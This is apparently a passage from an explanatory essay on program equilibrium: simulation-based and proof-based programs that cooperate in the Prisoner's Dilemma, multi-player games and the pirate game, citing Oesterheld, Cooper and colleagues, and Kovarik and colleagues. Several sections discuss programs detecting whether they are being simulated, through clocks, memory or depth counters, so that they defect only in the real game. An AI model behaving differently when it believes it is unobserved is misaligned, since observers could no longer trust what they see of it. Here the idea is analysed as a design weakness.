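| Row plays D2 | −2, 2 | 2, −2 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays U | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 5, 5 |

If Row considers D1, Column's best reply is R2, to which Row's best reply is D2. Column then prefers R1, which takes Row back to D1. Predictions that start from any of these four actions therefore cycle. U and L are best replies to each other, and they are the only actions that support a consistent set of predictions. Row can prove that U is good and that D1 and D2 are not.

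The Battle of the Sexes has two equilibria, one in which both play the board game and one in which both hike. If Row follows the first and Column follows the second, each player gets 0 and either could do better by switching, so the equilibria are not interchangeable.

The board game is a good decision for Row if Row predicts only that Column will choose it too. Column will choose it if Column predicts the same of Row, and these predictions stay consistent at every further level. But it is just as consistent for each to predict that the other will hike, and then the board game is a bad decision. Row's beliefs fit both cases, so Row can't use them to prove whether the board game is a good decision. The same holds for the hike. If Row kept searching for a proof either way, the search would never end.

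This resembles the two plain simulators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where (C, C) and (D, D) were both consistent and neither program could pick one. More calculation would not help in either case, because the rules allow more than one outcome. Rubinstein's matching defaults settle which outcome occurs in the Battle of the Sexes, and an agreement to hike whenever the reasoning is inconclusive would do the same.

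Matching pennies has no equilibrium without random choice, and in Hu and Kaneko's logic the player can prove that neither heads nor tails is a good decision. This answer is unwelcome, but it gives the player a reason to look for another way of choosing. Hu and Kaneko point out that in the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, the player may not even notice that the question has no answer. This lack of an answer has the same form as Gödel's theorem, but they trace it mainly to players deciding separately while their payoffs depend on each other.

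### What a designer has to give up

Because of the defier, a predictor that always halts and always names an action will be wrong about some opponents. A predictor that always halts but may answer "cannot tell" can avoid false predictions, for example by simulating the opponent up to a step limit and naming an action only if the simulation finishes. A predictor that simulates without a limit is right about every deterministic opponent that halts on its code, but it runs forever against the defier.

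A program that answers "cannot tell" avoids false predictions but can still lose. It has to choose a move, and if it plays heads whenever it can't tell, the defier can run it, see heads and play tails. In matching pennies, privately tossing a fair coin works better against such an opponent than any prediction. A program that does this halts at once. The toss inside the defier's simulation is independent of the toss in the game, so the defier wins only half the time and each side averages 0.

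How much such an opponent matters depends on the game. In matching pennies, Column should defy a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that always did the opposite of its opponent would play C against a defector and get −1 for its owner, who could have had 0 by submitting "play D", so few players would have reason to submit it. A designer may reasonably accept a predictor that fails against such a program if the predictor halts and cooperates with the programs people are likely to write.

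## Stopping the simulation at random, with two players

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld stops the regress by adding one line to the plain simulator:

```
with probability epsilon: play C
otherwise: run opponent_code on my_code until it returns an action, and play that action
```

The epsilon-grounded program begins every run with a private random draw. Its author chooses epsilon, a small positive number. If epsilon is 0.05, the program plays C in 5% of runs without looking at its opponent, and in the other 95% it simulates the opponent and copies the result.

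### Why two copies halt and cooperate

Suppose both players submit this program. Row's program makes a random draw and, unless the draw stops it, simulates Column's program. The simulated program makes its own draw and, unless stopped, simulates Row's program, and so on. There are at least n nested simulations only if the first n draws all fail to stop the chain. Each draw does so with probability 1 − ε, so the chance of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

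This chance approaches zero as n grows. A chain that never ended would have to pass every n, so it has probability zero. Row's program therefore halts with probability one, and so does Column's.

The last run in the chain plays C. The run that simulated it copies that move, and so does each earlier run, back to the one in the actual game. Row's chain and Column's chain use separate random draws and usually differ in length, but both end in C, so the outcome is (C, C).

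The plain simulators had two consistent outcomes, (C, C) and (D, D), but could not reach either. The random draw ends the chain of simulations, and the action played there determines the outcome. If the first line were "play D" instead, two copies would still halt, and both would play D. That pair would not be an equilibrium. With epsilon at 0.05, if one player switched to always playing C, the other would cooperate 95% of the time, and the player who switched would average 3 × 0.95 − 1 = 1.85 instead of 0.

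The players don't have to use the same program text. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, lets their epsilons differ and requires only one to be above zero. A plain simulator therefore halts against an epsilon-grounded program, because every second run in the chain still has a chance of stopping.

Whether the epsilon-grounded program halts still depends on its opponent. It halts with probability one against any opponent that halts with probability one when given the epsilon-grounded program's code. If the opponent loops forever, the epsilon-grounded program halts only when its first random draw stops it from simulating the opponent, which happens 5% of the time at an epsilon of 0.05.

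### How many simulations it takes

The average number of simulations is the sum of the chances of reaching at least one, at least two, and so on:

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

This gives an average of 19 simulations when epsilon is 0.05 and 99 when it is 0.01. Most runs are shorter than the average, because a few long chains pull it up. At 0.05, about half of all runs need 13 simulations or fewer, but about 8% need at least 50 and 0.6% need at least 100. No limit fixed in advance covers every run, so a referee who imposes a deadline will occasionally cut off two programs that were about to cooperate.

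### Why a random stop gives nothing away

A depth counter also ends the chain, but an opponent can read it and cooperate only in simulations. The epsilon-grounded program gives its opponent no such signal, because it runs the opponent's code on the same input that the code receives in the game. Each run of the opponent makes fresh random draws with the same probabilities, so the opponent defects in the simulation with the same probability as in the game.

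Stalling before a defection doesn't help the opponent either. The epsilon-grounded program has no timer, so it waits for the D and copies it.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which simulation fails to produce cooperation because agents can tell that they are not simulated. A device simulates two agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the result to the real agents before they choose. The simulated agents have no such device. Anyone who sees a result therefore knows that the game is real and that the other agent can no longer react, so both real agents defect, whatever the simulated agents did. Mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome.

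They then give the simulated agents the same device, and the agents simulated inside it too. To end the chain, the device refuses each request with a probability of, say, 1%. An agent who sees a result may now be either real or simulated. At that refusal rate, there are on average 99 simulated pairs for each real one. An agent gains from defecting only in the real game, while defecting in a simulation can cause the agents watching it to defect. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium.

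Unlike a program game, the device simulates both agents together and treats the agents themselves, rather than the people who submit them, as the players. But both arrangements work only if agents can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, which Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to ensure. On an ordinary computer, a program might check the clock or how many other runs are waiting in memory. An opponent that could do so could again keep track of how many simulations deep it is.

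### What a defector earns

Suppose Column submits "play D" against Row's ε-grounded program. Row's program plays C with probability ε and otherwise simulates Column's program and copies its move, D. Column gets 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, an average of 3ε. Column would have got 2 by cooperating, so switching to "play D" does not help Column as long as 3ε ≤ 2, or ε ≤ 2/3.

Column could also try defecting only some of the time. In these payoffs, a player who cooperates pays 1 and gives the other player 3. Suppose Column's program plays D with probability q against Row's. Row's program plays D only if it simulates and sees a D, which has probability (1 − ε)q. Column's average payoff is therefore

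3 × [1 − (1 − ε)q] − (1 − q) = 2 − (2 − 3ε)q.

If epsilon is below 2/3, each increase in q lowers this payoff. At an epsilon of 0.05, Column averages 1.815 by defecting a tenth of the time, 1.075 by defecting half the time and 0.15 by always defecting. At 2/3, Column gets 2 whatever q is, and above 2/3, Column does best by always defecting.

The formula covers any program Column might submit, provided the two programs halt against each other with probability one. However complicated the program, it has some probability q of defecting on Row's code, and only q affects the average payoff. One example is the defier, which now chooses between C and D. Row's random draws end the chain here, so both programs halt. At an epsilon of 0.05, the defier plays D about 51% of the time and averages 1.05, about half of what it would get by cooperating.

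Row pays a small price for cooperating without looking. Against "play D", Row's program gets −1 with probability epsilon and 0 otherwise, an average of −ε. A smaller epsilon reduces this loss but lengthens the chain:

| Epsilon | Average number of simulations between two copies | Chance of at least 100 simulations | Average payoff of "play D" against the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | practically 0 | 1.5 |
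| 0.1 | 9 | 0.003% | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.6% | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 37% | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 90% | 0.003 |

A pair of copies is an equilibrium at all five values. A player who worries mainly about running time could therefore choose 0.5, but would then lose 0.5 on average to a constant defector.

### A repeated game inside a single game

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game. Playing C without simulating the opponent corresponds to the first round, when there is no earlier move to copy. Simulating the opponent corresponds to looking at its move in the previous round.

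The deepest simulation starts last but corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and the actual game corresponds to the last round. Each draw ends the chain with probability epsilon, so the number of rounds is random, as in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability epsilon. When epsilon is 0.05, two copies go through 20 rounds on average, 19 simulated and one actual.

The same comparison explains a constant defector's payoff. Against tit for tat, the defector gets 3 in the first round and 0 in every later round. In the program game, only the actual game counts toward the payoff, and that game is the first round with probability ε, so the defector gets 3ε on average.

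The program can be adapted to other two-player games by changing what it plays when it doesn't look and how it responds to what it sees:

```
with probability epsilon: play first_move
otherwise: run opponent_code on my_code, and play response(the opponent's action)
```

Any strategy for a repeated game that depends only on the opponent's last move can fill these two places. Oesterheld proved that the resulting program inherits properties of the strategy. He told Filan that one of these is exploitability, which measures how much more an opponent can get than the player using the strategy. Tit for tat is slightly exploitable because it loses the first round to a defector, and the program is exploitable to the same degree.

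A strategy could also be slightly more generous than its opponent, to move both players towards cooperation. Suppose each player can contribute any whole number from 0 to 10 to a joint project. The program contributes 0 if it doesn't simulate its opponent, and otherwise contributes one more than the simulated opponent does, up to 10. When two copies play each other, each level of simulation therefore adds one to the contribution until it reaches 10. With epsilon at 0.05, a player contributes 7.6 on average and reaches 10 about 60% of the time. With epsilon at 0.01, the average rises to 9.5. The two players' chains of simulations stop independently, so one player may contribute 10 while the other contributes 3.

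Many familiar strategies don't fit this form. Filan raised the example of "win-stay, lose-switch", where a player repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. Grim trigger defects forever after a single defection, so it needs the whole history. A program could find out its own last move by also simulating itself, but then each run could start two others, and the runs might multiply faster than the random draws end them. Partly for this reason, as Cooper and colleagues point out, the program can't sustain all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem even with two players. With three or more players, simulating every opponent causes the same problem of multiplying runs.

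### The cost of a small epsilon

Filan objected that two copies waste time simulating each other when their answer never changes, and that they waste more as epsilon shrinks. Two programs that search for proofs about each other can cooperate by finding a proof of fixed length.

How small ε has to be depends on the game. Suppose cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by b, where b is more than 1. Mutual cooperation then gives each player b − 1, while a constant defector averages εb. Cooperation is stable if εb ≤ b − 1, which means that two copies must run at least 1/(b − 1) simulations on average. This minimum rises as the gain from mutual cooperation shrinks. It is half a simulation when b = 3, and 100 simulations when b = 1.01 and mutual cooperation earns each player just 0.01.

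These figures count simulations rather than steps. If a program can call another directly, each simulation adds a roughly fixed number of steps, and the average running time is finite. But suppose each program interprets the other's code and needs ten steps to carry out one step of it. Each step of a simulation inside a simulation then takes 100 steps, and each step at depth n takes 10ⁿ. The programs still halt with probability one, but the average running time is infinite unless epsilon is above 0.9, which is too high for cooperation to be stable with the usual payoffs.

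Long chains also cause problems when the opponent has a time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that BudgetBot, which has a one-second limit, can time out against the epsilon-grounded program and defect. If one second is enough for ten runs of an epsilon-grounded program with epsilon at 0.05, all ten draws fail to stop the chain in about 60% of games, and BudgetBot times out. With epsilon at 0.5, this would happen in about one game in a thousand.

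Oesterheld accepted Filan's point about waste but thought a clever compiler could remove much of it. A compiler that recognised two epsilon-grounded programs could draw the depth of the chain directly, take the first move and apply the responses in turn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could skip these steps and return C, because copying C any number of times gives C. Recognising this particular pattern is much easier than searching for proofs about arbitrary programs. If the compiler can't analyse the opponent's code, the program must still run the simulations in full.

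### Cooperating with "play C"

Filan also found it unfortunate that the program, like the plain simulator, cooperates with an opponent that would cooperate anyway. Oesterheld replied that tit for tat does the same in repeated games and that most people still regard it as a reasonable strategy.

He also gave a reason why defecting against "play C" could be a mistake. A sophisticated player might choose at random among several programs, including "play C" and a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with "play C". Suppose Column submits "play C" a quarter of the time and the other program the rest of the time. If Row's program defects against "play C", it gets 3 from "play C" and at most 0 from the other program, an average of at most 0.75. If it cooperates with "play C", it gets at least 2 from either.

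Row could still profit by defecting against the second program, so Column would add a third, which cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the second, and so on. Each program protects the one before it, much as each run in a chain of simulations protects the run it observes. An opponent that sees only the program "play C" can't tell whether that program came from such a set.

Whether this matters depends on who writes the programs. Filan pointed out that people submit careless programs to tournaments, and Oesterheld agreed that an entrant should mostly try to exploit them. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of the programs in such a contest do nothing useful. But he would suspect a scheme if a specialist in program games submitted a program that appeared to cooperate unconditionally.

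Changing the program to exploit unconditional cooperators is difficult because the program would have to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. The opponent responds to the program's code, and it isn't clear which altered code would represent "the same program, except that it defects". A programmer could add a rule to defect against any opponent that never examines the code it receives. Oesterheld considered such rules useful for winning tournaments but unsatisfying as a general solution.

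### Playing against programs that search for proofs

Other programs decide by searching for a proof about their opponent instead of running it. Oesterheld proved that the two kinds of program usually cooperate with each other, which matters because the people who write them might never have met.

The easiest case pairs an epsilon-grounded program with a program that plays C if it can prove "if I play C, my opponent plays C", and otherwise plays D. The epsilon-grounded program plays C if its random draw stops it, and otherwise simulates the proof-searching program and copies its move. If the proof-searching program plays C, the epsilon-grounded program therefore plays C too. This follows directly from the epsilon-grounded program's code, so the proof-searching program finds the proof and both programs play C. The epsilon-grounded program needs at most one simulation, because the proof-searching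 program never runs it.

Bounded FairBot has to prove more, namely that its opponent plays C, and the epsilon-grounded program's code does not directly guarantee this. Oesterheld used Löb's theorem to show that such a proof exists. He mostly ignored limits on proof length, so a version with a fixed search budget would need one large enough to find the proof.

Oesterheld treated a program's randomness as an endless string of random bits that it receives as input, to avoid needing a theory of probability in proofs about random programs. If epsilon is 1/32, the program plays C when its first five bits are all 0 and otherwise simulates, so a proof needs to consider only these two cases. Proving that two epsilon-grounded programs halt with probability one may be harder, but none of his results about proof-searching programs depends on it.

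The one exception involves PrudentBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues designed to exploit unconditional cooperators. It plays C only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against "play D". The epsilon-grounded program doesn't meet the second condition, because it cooperates with "play D" with probability epsilon. PrudentBot therefore defects, and the epsilon-grounded program also plays D, except when it cooperates at random without simulating its opponent. Oesterheld proposes relaxing the second condition so that the opponent only has to defect against "play D" with a high enough probability. If epsilon is 0.05, both programs play C as long as the required probability is at most 95%.

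## Stopping the simulation at random, with three or more players

When the epsilon-grounded program faces one opponent, it starts at most one simulation, so the simulations form a single chain that a random draw eventually ends. The obvious extension to three players is to play C with probability ε and otherwise simulate both opponents. Each of those simulations may then start two more, so the simulations form a branching tree.

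If epsilon is 0.05, each run starts an average of 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 simulations. The second level of simulations then has an average of 3.61 runs, and the tenth has an average of 613. Each run still has a 5% chance of stopping at random, but this ends only one branch of the tree, and the program can't halt until every branch has ended.

### The chance of halting

Let f(t) be the probability that a run halts with at most t levels of simulation below it. A run with no simulations below it must have stopped at its own draw, so f(0) = ε. For larger t, either the run's own draw stops it or both its simulations must halt within t − 1 levels:

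f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) f(t − 1)².

At an epsilon of 0.05, this gives 5%, then 5.24%, then 5.26%, after which it barely changes. The limit f must satisfy f = ε + (1 − ε)f², which factorises as

(1 − f)(ε − (1 − ε)f) = 0.

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). The sequence starts below both and rises toward the smaller one. It can't pass ε/(1 − ε), because if f(t − 1) is at most that value, then f(t) is at most ε + ε²/(1 − ε), which equals ε/(1 − ε). For any ε below 1/2, the program therefore halts with probability only ε/(1 − ε). When ε is 0.05, this is 1/19, or about 5.3%, so almost every run that doesn't stop at its first draw runs forever. The three programs draw independently, so all three halt in only one game in 6,859.

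A smaller epsilon makes this worse, and at 0.01 the program halts about 1% of the time. If epsilon is 1/2 or more, the program halts with probability one. But at exactly 1/2, each run starts one simulation on average, so the expected number of simulations is 1 at every level and the expected total is infinite. At 0.6, the expected total is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if each run starts more than one simulation on average, the programs have a positive chance of never halting, no matter how the number of simulations varies from run to run. A program that simulates ten opponents whenever it doesn't stop would need an epsilon of at least 0.9, so it would cooperate without simulating anyone at least nine times out of ten.

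### Watching one opponent at random

A program can run only one simulation by picking an opponent at random, which is enough in some games. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma that Cooper and colleagues describe, a cooperator gives 1 to every player, including herself, and a defector keeps 2 for herself. Each player gets 3 if all three cooperate. If only one defects, she gets 4.

Suppose each program plays C with probability ε and otherwise simulates a random opponent and copies its action. If player 1 always defects, let p be the probability that each of the others defects in response. Player 2's program simulates player 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2 and player 3, who defects with probability p, equally often. So

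p = (1 − ε)/2 + p(1 − ε)/2, which gives p = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

At an epsilon of 0.05, p is about 0.905. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 for each opponent who defects in response, an average loss of 1.81. Cooperation is stable for any epsilon up to 1/3. A defection here punishes everyone, so it doesn't matter whether player 2 is reacting to player 1 or player 3.

In other games, the programs have to punish the right player. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can do nothing, or can take 3 from either of the others and give it to the remaining one. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. Player 2's payoffs are as follows:

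| Player 1 | Player 3 | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | cooperates | 6 | 11 |
| punishes player 2 | cooperates | 3 | 8 |
| does nothing | defects | 3 | 8 |
| punishes player 2 | defects | 0 | 5 |

Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, and each of the other two players can take away only 3, so both must respond to deter player 2. The same holds for player 3.

Suppose player 1's program checks a random opponent and punishes any defector it finds. If player 2 always defects, player 3's program usually observes this and defects too. Player 1's program then finds a defector whichever opponent it checks, so it punishes player 3 about as often as player 2. Punishing player 3 gives 3 to player 2, so the two punishments cancel out for player 2. Player 2 loses only 3 from player 3's defection and still gains overall by defecting. Player 1's program could check player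 2 more often, but that would deter player 3 less, and Cooper and colleagues show that no way of dividing the checks deters both.

Simulating both opponents with an epsilon of 1/2 or more would halt, but it wouldn't deter them either. Players 1 and 3 would each act without simulating anyone at least half the time, so together they would take away at most 3 on average.

### One stopping point for the whole tree

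Cooper and colleagues repair the program by making every branch of the tree stop at the same place. All the programs receive the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each program chooses which part of the list its simulations receive. Counting positions in the list from 0, the program works like this:

```
T = how many shared numbers come before the first one below epsilon
for t = 1 to T:
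    run every program on the shared numbers from position T + 1 - t onwards
    record their actions as round t
play policy(the recorded rounds)
```

They call this a correlated epsilon-grounded program. It treats the actual game as the last round of a repeated game and uses T to determine how many rounds came before. The policy can be any rule for playing that repeated game, including one that depends on the whole history of play.

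Suppose epsilon is 0.05 and the shared numbers begin 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, 0.47. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so T = 3. Each program then simulates three rounds before it plays:

| Round | Numbers the programs receive | Rounds they simulate first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02, 0.47, … | none |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.02, 0.47, … | 1 |
| 3 | 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … | 1 and 2 |
| 4, the actual game | 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, … | 1, 2 and 3 |

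In round 1, the first number is below epsilon, so the programs play their opening moves without simulating anyone. In round 2, each program runs all three programs on the round 1 numbers and responds to what they do. In round 3, each program does this for both earlier rounds. The simulations still branch, but every branch ends at 0.02.

We can prove that these programs halt by induction on T. As in the two-player chain, a number below epsilon eventually comes up with probability one, so T is finite. Every simulation receives a list that starts further along than the list of the program that started it, so its T is smaller. A run with T = 0 starts no simulations and halts. A run with T = 1 starts only runs with T = 0, so it also halts, and the argument continues up to any finite T. If the players choose different epsilons, the same argument works with T counted using the smallest one.

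Cooper and colleagues assume that a program can compare a random number with epsilon instantly. A real program would read the digits one at a time, and the number could match epsilon for many digits before it differed.

If one player submits a different kind of program, the other players' programs will still halt as long as the new program never simulates itself, starts only finitely many simulations, and removes no more than a fixed number of entries from the front of the list. A program that runs player 1's program on the unshortened list and copies its action meets these conditions. Two programs of this kind could still run each other forever, because neither would move the other towards the stopping point.

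A program can't use T to determine whether it is in a simulation, as it could with a depth counter, because T has no fixed value in the actual game. If T = 2, two rounds come before the program's own and an unknown number, possibly none, come after. The program could therefore be in the actual game or in the third round of a longer one.

### Storing results

The correlated programs halt with probability one, but they repeat a lot of work. With three players, a run with T = 1 starts 3 simulations. A run with T = 2 starts 6 directly, and the 3 in its second round each start 3 more, for a total of 15. In general, a run leads to 4ᵀ − 1 simulations, although only 3T of them are distinct.

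| T | Chance of reaching at least T, at epsilon 0.05 | Simulations by one program | Different simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 86% | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 60% | 1,048,575 | 30 |
| 19 | 38% | about 275 billion | 57 |

For three copies, each extra round multiplies the work by about 4 but is only 1 − ε times as likely as the one before, so the average running time is infinite unless ε is above 3/4. More generally, Cooper and colleagues prove that the average running time is infinite whenever at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2.

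The remedy is memoization, which means storing each simulation's result and looking it up the next time a program needs it. This works because the random numbers are part of the input, so the same program always returns the same action on the same part of the list. At an epsilon of 0.05, T averages 19, so a program needs 57 simulations on average.

The average running time is then finite and polynomial in 1/ε, if the time a policy takes is polynomial in the length of the history. If a policy reads the history once, halving ε at most roughly quadruples the average time.

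### Punishing the player who defected first

In the game where player 1 can punish the others, correlated programs can use the following policies to sustain cooperation. Player 1 does nothing until someone defects, and then punishes whoever defected first. Players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects, and then defect. Because the programs record the rounds in order, player 1's program can distinguish the original defection from the response to it.

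Suppose player 2 submits "play D". With probability ε, T is 0 and the others act without looking, so player 2 gets 11. Otherwise both respond and player 2 gets 5. The average is

11ε + 5(1 − ε) = 5 + 6ε,

which is less than the 6 from cooperating if epsilon is below 1/6. At an epsilon of 0.05, player 2 would average 5.3, and at 0.2, 6.2. Defecting only sometimes, or only in later rounds, doesn't help when epsilon is below 1/6.

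The same approach works for any finite game with any number of players. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem: for any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, some set of correlated programs is an equilibrium with those payoffs if epsilon is small enough.

Shared random numbers also allow payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players can use a shared number to choose the board game together half the time and the hike the other half, so each averages 1.5. If they randomised independently, they would sometimes choose different activities and get nothing.

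If a player's program also uses private random numbers, a simulation can't reproduce the numbers it draws in the actual game. So when the simulated program reads its private numbers to choose an action, the correlated program records a special mark instead of that action. Its policy can then treat the mark as a deviation and punish it.

### What the pirates lose without shared numbers

The programs can also work without shared random numbers. Each then receives a private list and passes shortened versions of it to the programs it simulates. Cooper and colleagues call these uncorrelated epsilon-grounded programs. As before, they halt because one list determines where all of a program's simulations stop. Storing results makes their average running time finite too. But in the actual game, different programs have different lists, so they don't always agree about whether someone has defected.

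This makes no difference in the game where player 1 punishes the others. Each player's payoff there is a sum of amounts, each depending on one player's action, so whether two punishments arrive together doesn't change the average payoff. Cooperation is again stable for an epsilon below 1/6, and Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games whose payoffs add up in this way.

In their pirate game, a punishment requires two players to act together. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

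- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If at least two hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split and each pirate gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two hire a lawyer, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, or a lone defector gets 14. Everyone else gets 0.
- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

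If the programs share their random numbers, each can cooperate until it records a deviation and then hire a lawyer. A pirate who always defects gets 14 if T is 0, which happens with probability ε, and 9 otherwise, for an average of 9 + 5ε. Cooperation is stable for any ε up to 1/5.

Without shared numbers, a pirate still doesn't gain by always defecting. At an epsilon of 0.05, both of the other pirates look about 90% of the time, and the defector averages 9.49. But pirate 1 can do better by defecting in only some games. Her program finds the stopping point in its list, reads the next number, and defects if that number is below 3/4.

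Every simulation that pirate 2's program runs uses part of the same list, with the same stopping point and the same number after it, so the program observes pirate 1 either defecting in every round or cooperating in every round. The same is true of pirate 3's program, which uses a different list. Each program observes a defection at most 3/4 of the time, so both observe one at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1's own list is independent of the other two.

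If they respond by hiring lawyers, pirate 1 gets 9 when both observe a defection. The rest of the time, she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she doesn't, an average of 13. Altogether she averages at least

9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. The others could defect in response instead, but pirate 1 comes first in the order and still gets 14 whenever she defects. She then averages at least 10.66. With a shared list, the trick fails because both of the others observe a defection in exactly the games in which she defects, except when T is 0.

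Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only by running each other's code can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates if they have no shared numbers and aren't allowed to loop forever as a punishment.

The proof uses the depth of a program's simulations as its time step, since a program can observe only what the others do at earlier steps. Suppose pirate 1 defects from step t on, where t is the latest step she reaches at least 3/4 of the time. For lawyers to deter her, pirate 2 must observe this at least 3/4 of the time, so he must get at least one step further that often. He could then defect from his later step, and to deter him pirate 1 would have to get further still at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the choice of t.

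Tennenholtz's programs, which compare source code, can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared numbers. Simulation cannot, though it avoids those programs' sensitivity to an extra space in the code.

Simulating an opponent more than once can sometimes make up for the lack of shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues give a two-player example in which player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. Sending doubles the money, and player 2 can keep all 6 dollars or return 4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns 4, player 2 can keep everything a quarter of the time and average 2.25 dollars, rather than the 2 it gets by always returning 4. If player 1 instead runs two simulations with independent random numbers and sends the money only if player 2 returns 4 in both, player 2 can't raise its average above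 2 dollars by sometimes keeping everything. Player 2's program returns 4 dollars without simulating anyone, so both programs halt.

The players might also be able to create shared numbers themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a random string of bits, called a seed, in the program they submit. The programs combine the seeds bit by bit, writing 1 where an odd number of the seeds have a 1 and 0 elsewhere, and use the result to generate the list. For example, 0110, 1011 and 0001 combine to 1100. No player can bias the result if the others choose their seeds at random.

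A seed of fixed length can produce only finitely many lists, so T has a largest possible value. A program that detected it had reached this value could rule out being in a simulation and defect safely, as it could with a depth counter. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds the largest value would take too much computation to find, but leave the question to later work.

### Correlated stopping and joint simulation

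DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, also stop all the branches together, but in games where players have private information. Each player's program can commit to disclose that information if the others do the same. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives conditions under which the players reach an outcome that is efficient given all their private information.

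In Cooper and colleagues' account of this design, the programs share a random device that gives the same output to every program at the same simulation depth. With probability ε, the output is a signal to stop simulating and play an agreed strategy. Otherwise, each program simulates all its opponents once, plays the agreed strategy if they all do, and punishes a deviator if they don't. All branches of the simulation end at the same depth, so the programs halt with probability one.

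The correlated programs do the device's job themselves, by shortening the lists they pass on. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs also return their probabilities of playing each action, so one simulation shows exactly how an opponent randomises. Cooper and colleagues' programs observe only single actions, but they can respond to a longer history.

The recursive joint simulation of Kovarik and colleagues avoids branching because its device simulates all the players together. Each level therefore contains one simulated game, however many players there are.

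Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to a repeated game in which each later round counts for less. If the device refuses 1% of requests, the chance that exactly k simulated games precede the actual game is 0.99ᵏ × 0.01. That is also the weight of the corresponding round in a repeated game where each round counts for 1% less than the one before. A strategy therefore earns the same average payoff in both settings, and the folk theorem for repeated games carries over to any number of players. However long a history an agent observes, the chance that its game is real is 1%.

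Cooper and colleagues describe their correlated programs as roughly a decentralised version of this device. A central device keeps the simulations in a single chain without storing results, but all the players must hand their decisions to agents that the device can simulate.

The folk theorem also allows unfair outcomes. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a strategy that requires the other agent to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10 and punishes any refusal. They expect players to agree to use the device only if it leaves all of them better off than the ordinary game would.

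## Searching for a proof within a fixed budget

An agent can learn what a program will do without running it. Anyone who reads the program "count to a billion, then play C" knows that it will play C, and needs far fewer than a billion steps to work this out. A program can do something similar by searching for a mathematical proof about its opponent's code. Barasz and colleagues studied the simplest program of this kind, which they named FairBot:

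```
if there is a proof that opponent_code plays C on my_code: play C
otherwise: play D
```

The proof has to follow from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers. PA can describe programs because a program's text can be encoded as a number and its steps as calculations on numbers. FairBot refers to its own code by quining, as CliqueBot does. If PA is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, because it plays C only when it finds a proof that its opponent plays C too.

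A computer could carry out FairBot's first instruction by listing all strings of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a proof of the required statement. The check is mechanical, since every line of a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The search ends when it reaches a proof, as it does against "play C", but no proof exists against "play D", so the search never ends and FairBot never reaches its second instruction.

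FairBot could also look for a proof that its opponent plays D, and stop at whichever proof it found first. It would then halt against "play D". But the search would still run forever against a program that never acts, and against the defier, which would falsify whatever FairBot proved about it.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the problem by treating agents as statements of arithmetic instead of programs to be run. FairBot's action is C if the proof exists and D if it doesn't, so it always has an action, even when no search could determine which. Barasz and colleagues call this a "bait-and-switch" and justify it by noting that their tools also have versions with limits on proof length. Proofs about the programs themselves would depend on delicate estimates of those lengths.

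### Löb's theorem

When two FairBots meet, each plays C only if there is a proof that the other does. Both (C, C) and (D, D) seem consistent with this, as they did for two plain simulators. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that the FairBots play (C, C). His argument relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which uses the following notation:

- P is any statement that PA can express.
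- PA ⊢ P means that PA has a proof of P.
- □P is the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a PA proof of P.
- → means "implies", and ∧ means "and".

PA ⊢ P is a claim that people make about PA, whereas □P is a statement that can itself appear inside a PA proof. Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

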